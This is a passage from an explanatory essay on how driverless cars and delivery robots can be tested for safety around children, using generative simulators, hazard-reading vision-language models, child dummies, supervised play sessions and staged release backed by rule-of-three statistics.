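NVIDIA's simulator is meant to supply behaviour missing from the records. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) state in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* that it can generate unpredictable pedestrian movements in real time while a driving system responds. But pedestrians can be unpredictable in ways that children are not, and random swerving would poorly prepare a planner for children playing tag. Wayve, a British driverless-car company, launched a similar model called GAIA-3 to evaluate its own software. James (2025) reports the argument for it in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now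 available for autonomous driving validation*. Real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce, so companies now rely heavily on test tracks.

*HelloWorld* (2026) describes another generative model. It reports that other traffic does not react to the car and that the model's output is not a validated simulator. The model also has a limited memory, so it may not show the same street the same way when the car returns. If a girl walks behind a van and the model does not retain her, she may never come out, and the car could pass a test that it should have failed.

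Generated data can be used for training as well as testing. *OpenLongTail* (2026) creates extra footage of rare driving situations and tests driving software on four kinds (complex junctions, cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks), with no separate category for children. Before any extra training, two versions of one driving model collided in about 60% of these test runs.

### Checking invented children against real ones

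A simulator's makers can test its realism by comparing it with recordings they did not use to build it. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) reports such a test for 1,715 simulated vehicles. The test measured how far the vehicles' acceleration, relative speed and time to collision overlapped with those in real driving logs.

The same calculation works for children. Suppose that real children near a robot spend 50% of their time walking, 30% running and 20% standing, and simulated ones spend 70%, 10% and 20%. Adding the smaller figure from each pair gives an overlap of 50 + 10 + 20 = 80%. The overlap is fairly high even though the simulated children run only a third as much as real ones, and the planner needs training on running most. Designers should therefore check the dangerous behaviours separately.

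Developers also need to check how the simulator combines behaviours. A simulated child may run as often as a real one but never towards the robot. The recordings they hold back for testing should come from different children and different days than those used to build the simulator, because a simulator that has copied one girl's habits will seem realistic if she also appears in the test.

A designer could test a simulated child against the road-crossing experiment in Iowa by fitting it to the results for ages 6, 10 and 14, then checking whether it gets hit in about 6% of crossings at age 8 and 2% at age 12, as the real children did. Most simulated pedestrians would probably fail this test because their makers want them to cross sensibly. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* treats fewer collisions than CARLA's standard pedestrian as an improvement. That is reasonable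 for adults, but a realistic simulated six-year-old would sometimes get hit.

The most convincing evidence would be that training on simulated children reduces mistakes with real ones. Zeng had this evidence for children at desks. Getting it for children who tease robots requires recording real children with a robot, so simulation reduces the need for such recordings but doesn't remove it.

### Reading the scene

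A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow. Engineers used to write this kind of knowledge into software one rule at a time, such as the rule that a child may emerge from behind a stopped bus. Vision-language models could supply much more of it, because they have learned from huge collections of pictures and text.

In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 523 driving scenes in which something visible hinted at a hazard that was still hidden, such as a car ahead braking for no obvious reason. The hazard appeared a median of 1.63 seconds after the hint. The researchers trained seven models to identify the hint, infer the hazard and recommend an action. Another model scored the answers against experts' explanations, on scales from 0 to 1.

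The model that was best at avoiding unsupported claims about danger scored only 0.26 on that measure. It scored 0.39 for identifying the real hazard but 0.81 for its recommended action. It often recommended a sensible action for the wrong reason, presumably because slowing down is right for most hidden hazards. The team inspected weak answers and found that the most common fault, present in 81% of them, was attaching an action or position to the wrong road user. A model with this fault might correctly detect a ball and a boy, but slow the car for a boy who is safely behind a fence and miss the one chasing the ball.

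This model is also too slow. It took 2.35 seconds to produce a full answer on a data-centre chip, and by then the hazard in a typical scene would have been visible for 0.7 seconds. A car at 17 miles an hour travels more than five metres in 0.7 seconds. A smaller model took 1.49 seconds, which left almost no time for braking. To respond to a rolling ball, a car therefore needs a fast detector with a simple rule attached.

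Vision-language models suit signs of danger that stay in view for many seconds, such as a school gate, a playground or a row of cars letting children out, because a two-second delay hardly matters there. The model could set a lower top speed for the whole street and leave the braking to faster software. Waymo's cars divide the work in a similar way, using one component for quick reactions and a vision-language model for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle that the car should avoid even though the lane is clear.

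Such a model should be able to lower a robot's speed but not raise it. A false alarm then only delays the robot, and a wrong "all clear" has no effect. This matters most when the model judges whether a child is alone, because it may mistake a father five metres behind his son for a stranger, or a stranger walking alongside for the father. A robot that treats every child as unaccompanied will sometimes be slower than necessary, but one that speeds up when it thinks it has found a parent will sometimes do so near a child who has nobody to pull them back.

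### Dummies and play sessions

Car-safety programmes have tested cars with child dummies for years. In Euro NCAP's test, a dummy the size of a seven-year-old comes out from behind parked cars at 5 kilometres an hour while the car approaches at a set speed. This is repeatable and nobody can get hurt, and it has given manufacturers a strong reason to fit automatic brakes that work for children.

But 5 kilometres an hour is about 1.4 metres a second, an adult's ordinary walking pace. A car passing two metres from the parked vehicles can do 19 miles an hour and still stop for someone at that pace, but only 7 miles an hour if the child is running. The dummy also never turns back. And the testers fix the car's speed, so a cautious car that would have slowed down beside the parked vehicles gets no credit for it. A test for driverless cars should let the car choose its speed, and should sometimes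 leave the dummy out so that the car can't pass just by recognising the test.

Makers of delivery robots could do something similar cheaply, with a padded dummy on a motorised platform that comes out from behind a bin at different speeds and sometimes stops or reverses. A dummy can't reproduce how a curious child behaves, so real children have to meet the robot at some point.

The safest way to arrange this is a supervised play session with a light, soft copy of the robot. A 5-kilogram copy with a foam body can drive and react like a 50-kilogram delivery robot while an adult holds a stop button. At 4 kilometres an hour, the copy would put about 2.3 joules into a collision with a standing four-year-old, less than a third of the energy the real robot would. Children may treat a foam robot more roughly than a hard one, so the session could test the planner more strictly but be a poor guide to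 how often children hit real robots.

A team could instead let the old software drive while the new software only records what it would have done. This works for testing detection, since the child is in the same place whichever program is driving, but not for testing responses, because the recording doesn't show how the child would have reacted to them. For example, if the new planner would have backed away, the child might have followed.

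An ethics board will expect parents to consent, and the children should be able to refuse or leave even if their parents have agreed. Deciding what to tell the children is harder. As with the angry robots, inviting them to block the robot may change how they behave, but without an invitation they may be too polite to try. Stepping in front of a robot that stops could also teach seven-year-olds that machines always stop, so the team ought to tell them clearly before they go home that a car may not.

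Small sessions miss rare behaviour. If one child in 20 would crawl under the robot, a session with 23 children has a 31% chance of including none who would. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 children.

### Release in stages

Robots usually run into unexpected problems in their first weeks in public. Liang and colleagues describe a university trial in which one of the robot's motors overheated, because the place was busier than expected and nobody had tested the robot among so many people. Their checklist recommends simulation and laboratory tests, then tests at the site, and visits at the same time of day as the planned trial. For a robot that will pass a school, that means visiting when the children come out. The checklist also recommends that the staff who handle the robot write down unusual behaviour.

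A company can then release the robot in stages. It might start with a few slow robots, each with a member of staff walking nearby, and allow higher speeds or remove the escort only after enough encounters with children have gone well. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how many encounters are enough. If each encounter has a probability p of injuring a child, the chance of no injury in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n encounters without an injury, the company can be 95% confident that the risk per encounter is below about 3/n.

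Suppose a fleet of robots meets 3,000 children a day and injures none in 100 days. That is 300,000 encounters, so the upper bound on the injury rate is one in 100,000. The record therefore can't rule out a rate at which the fleet would injure a child about every 33 days. After the collision in Palo Alto, Knightscope cited 25,000 miles without a known incident. With the same confidence, that record rules out only rates above one incident in about 8,300 miles.

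The rule also assumes that the company hears about every injury. If parents report only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Encounters with adults don't count towards n, so if a robot has passed 100,000 people, 3% of them children, the company can conclude only that the risk per child is probably below one in 1,000. And n goes back to zero when an update changes how the robot behaves, unless the company can show that the change doesn't affect children. A company that updates its planner every month may never collect enough encounters to show that any one version is safe.

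Companies can learn faster from near misses than from injuries, because near misses are more common. A useful report would record how close the robot came to the child and at what speed, when it first detected the child, which software it was running and whether staff had to step in. If 3,000 encounters include 30 near misses, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, precise enough to compare two versions of the software. Nobody knows how many near misses correspond to one injury, so a low near-miss rate can't replace a count of injuries.

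Waymo trains its software on incidents involving its own driverless cars. Software searches the cars' logs for poor driving, engineers generate better responses to the same events, and the company tests the retrained software in simulation before release. The same process would work for a delivery robot, and it would supply the missing recordings of children reacting to the robot itself. But the robot's makers would learn about some dangers only after a child had encountered them, which is a strong reason to keep the robot slow, light and accompanied while those recordings are still few.
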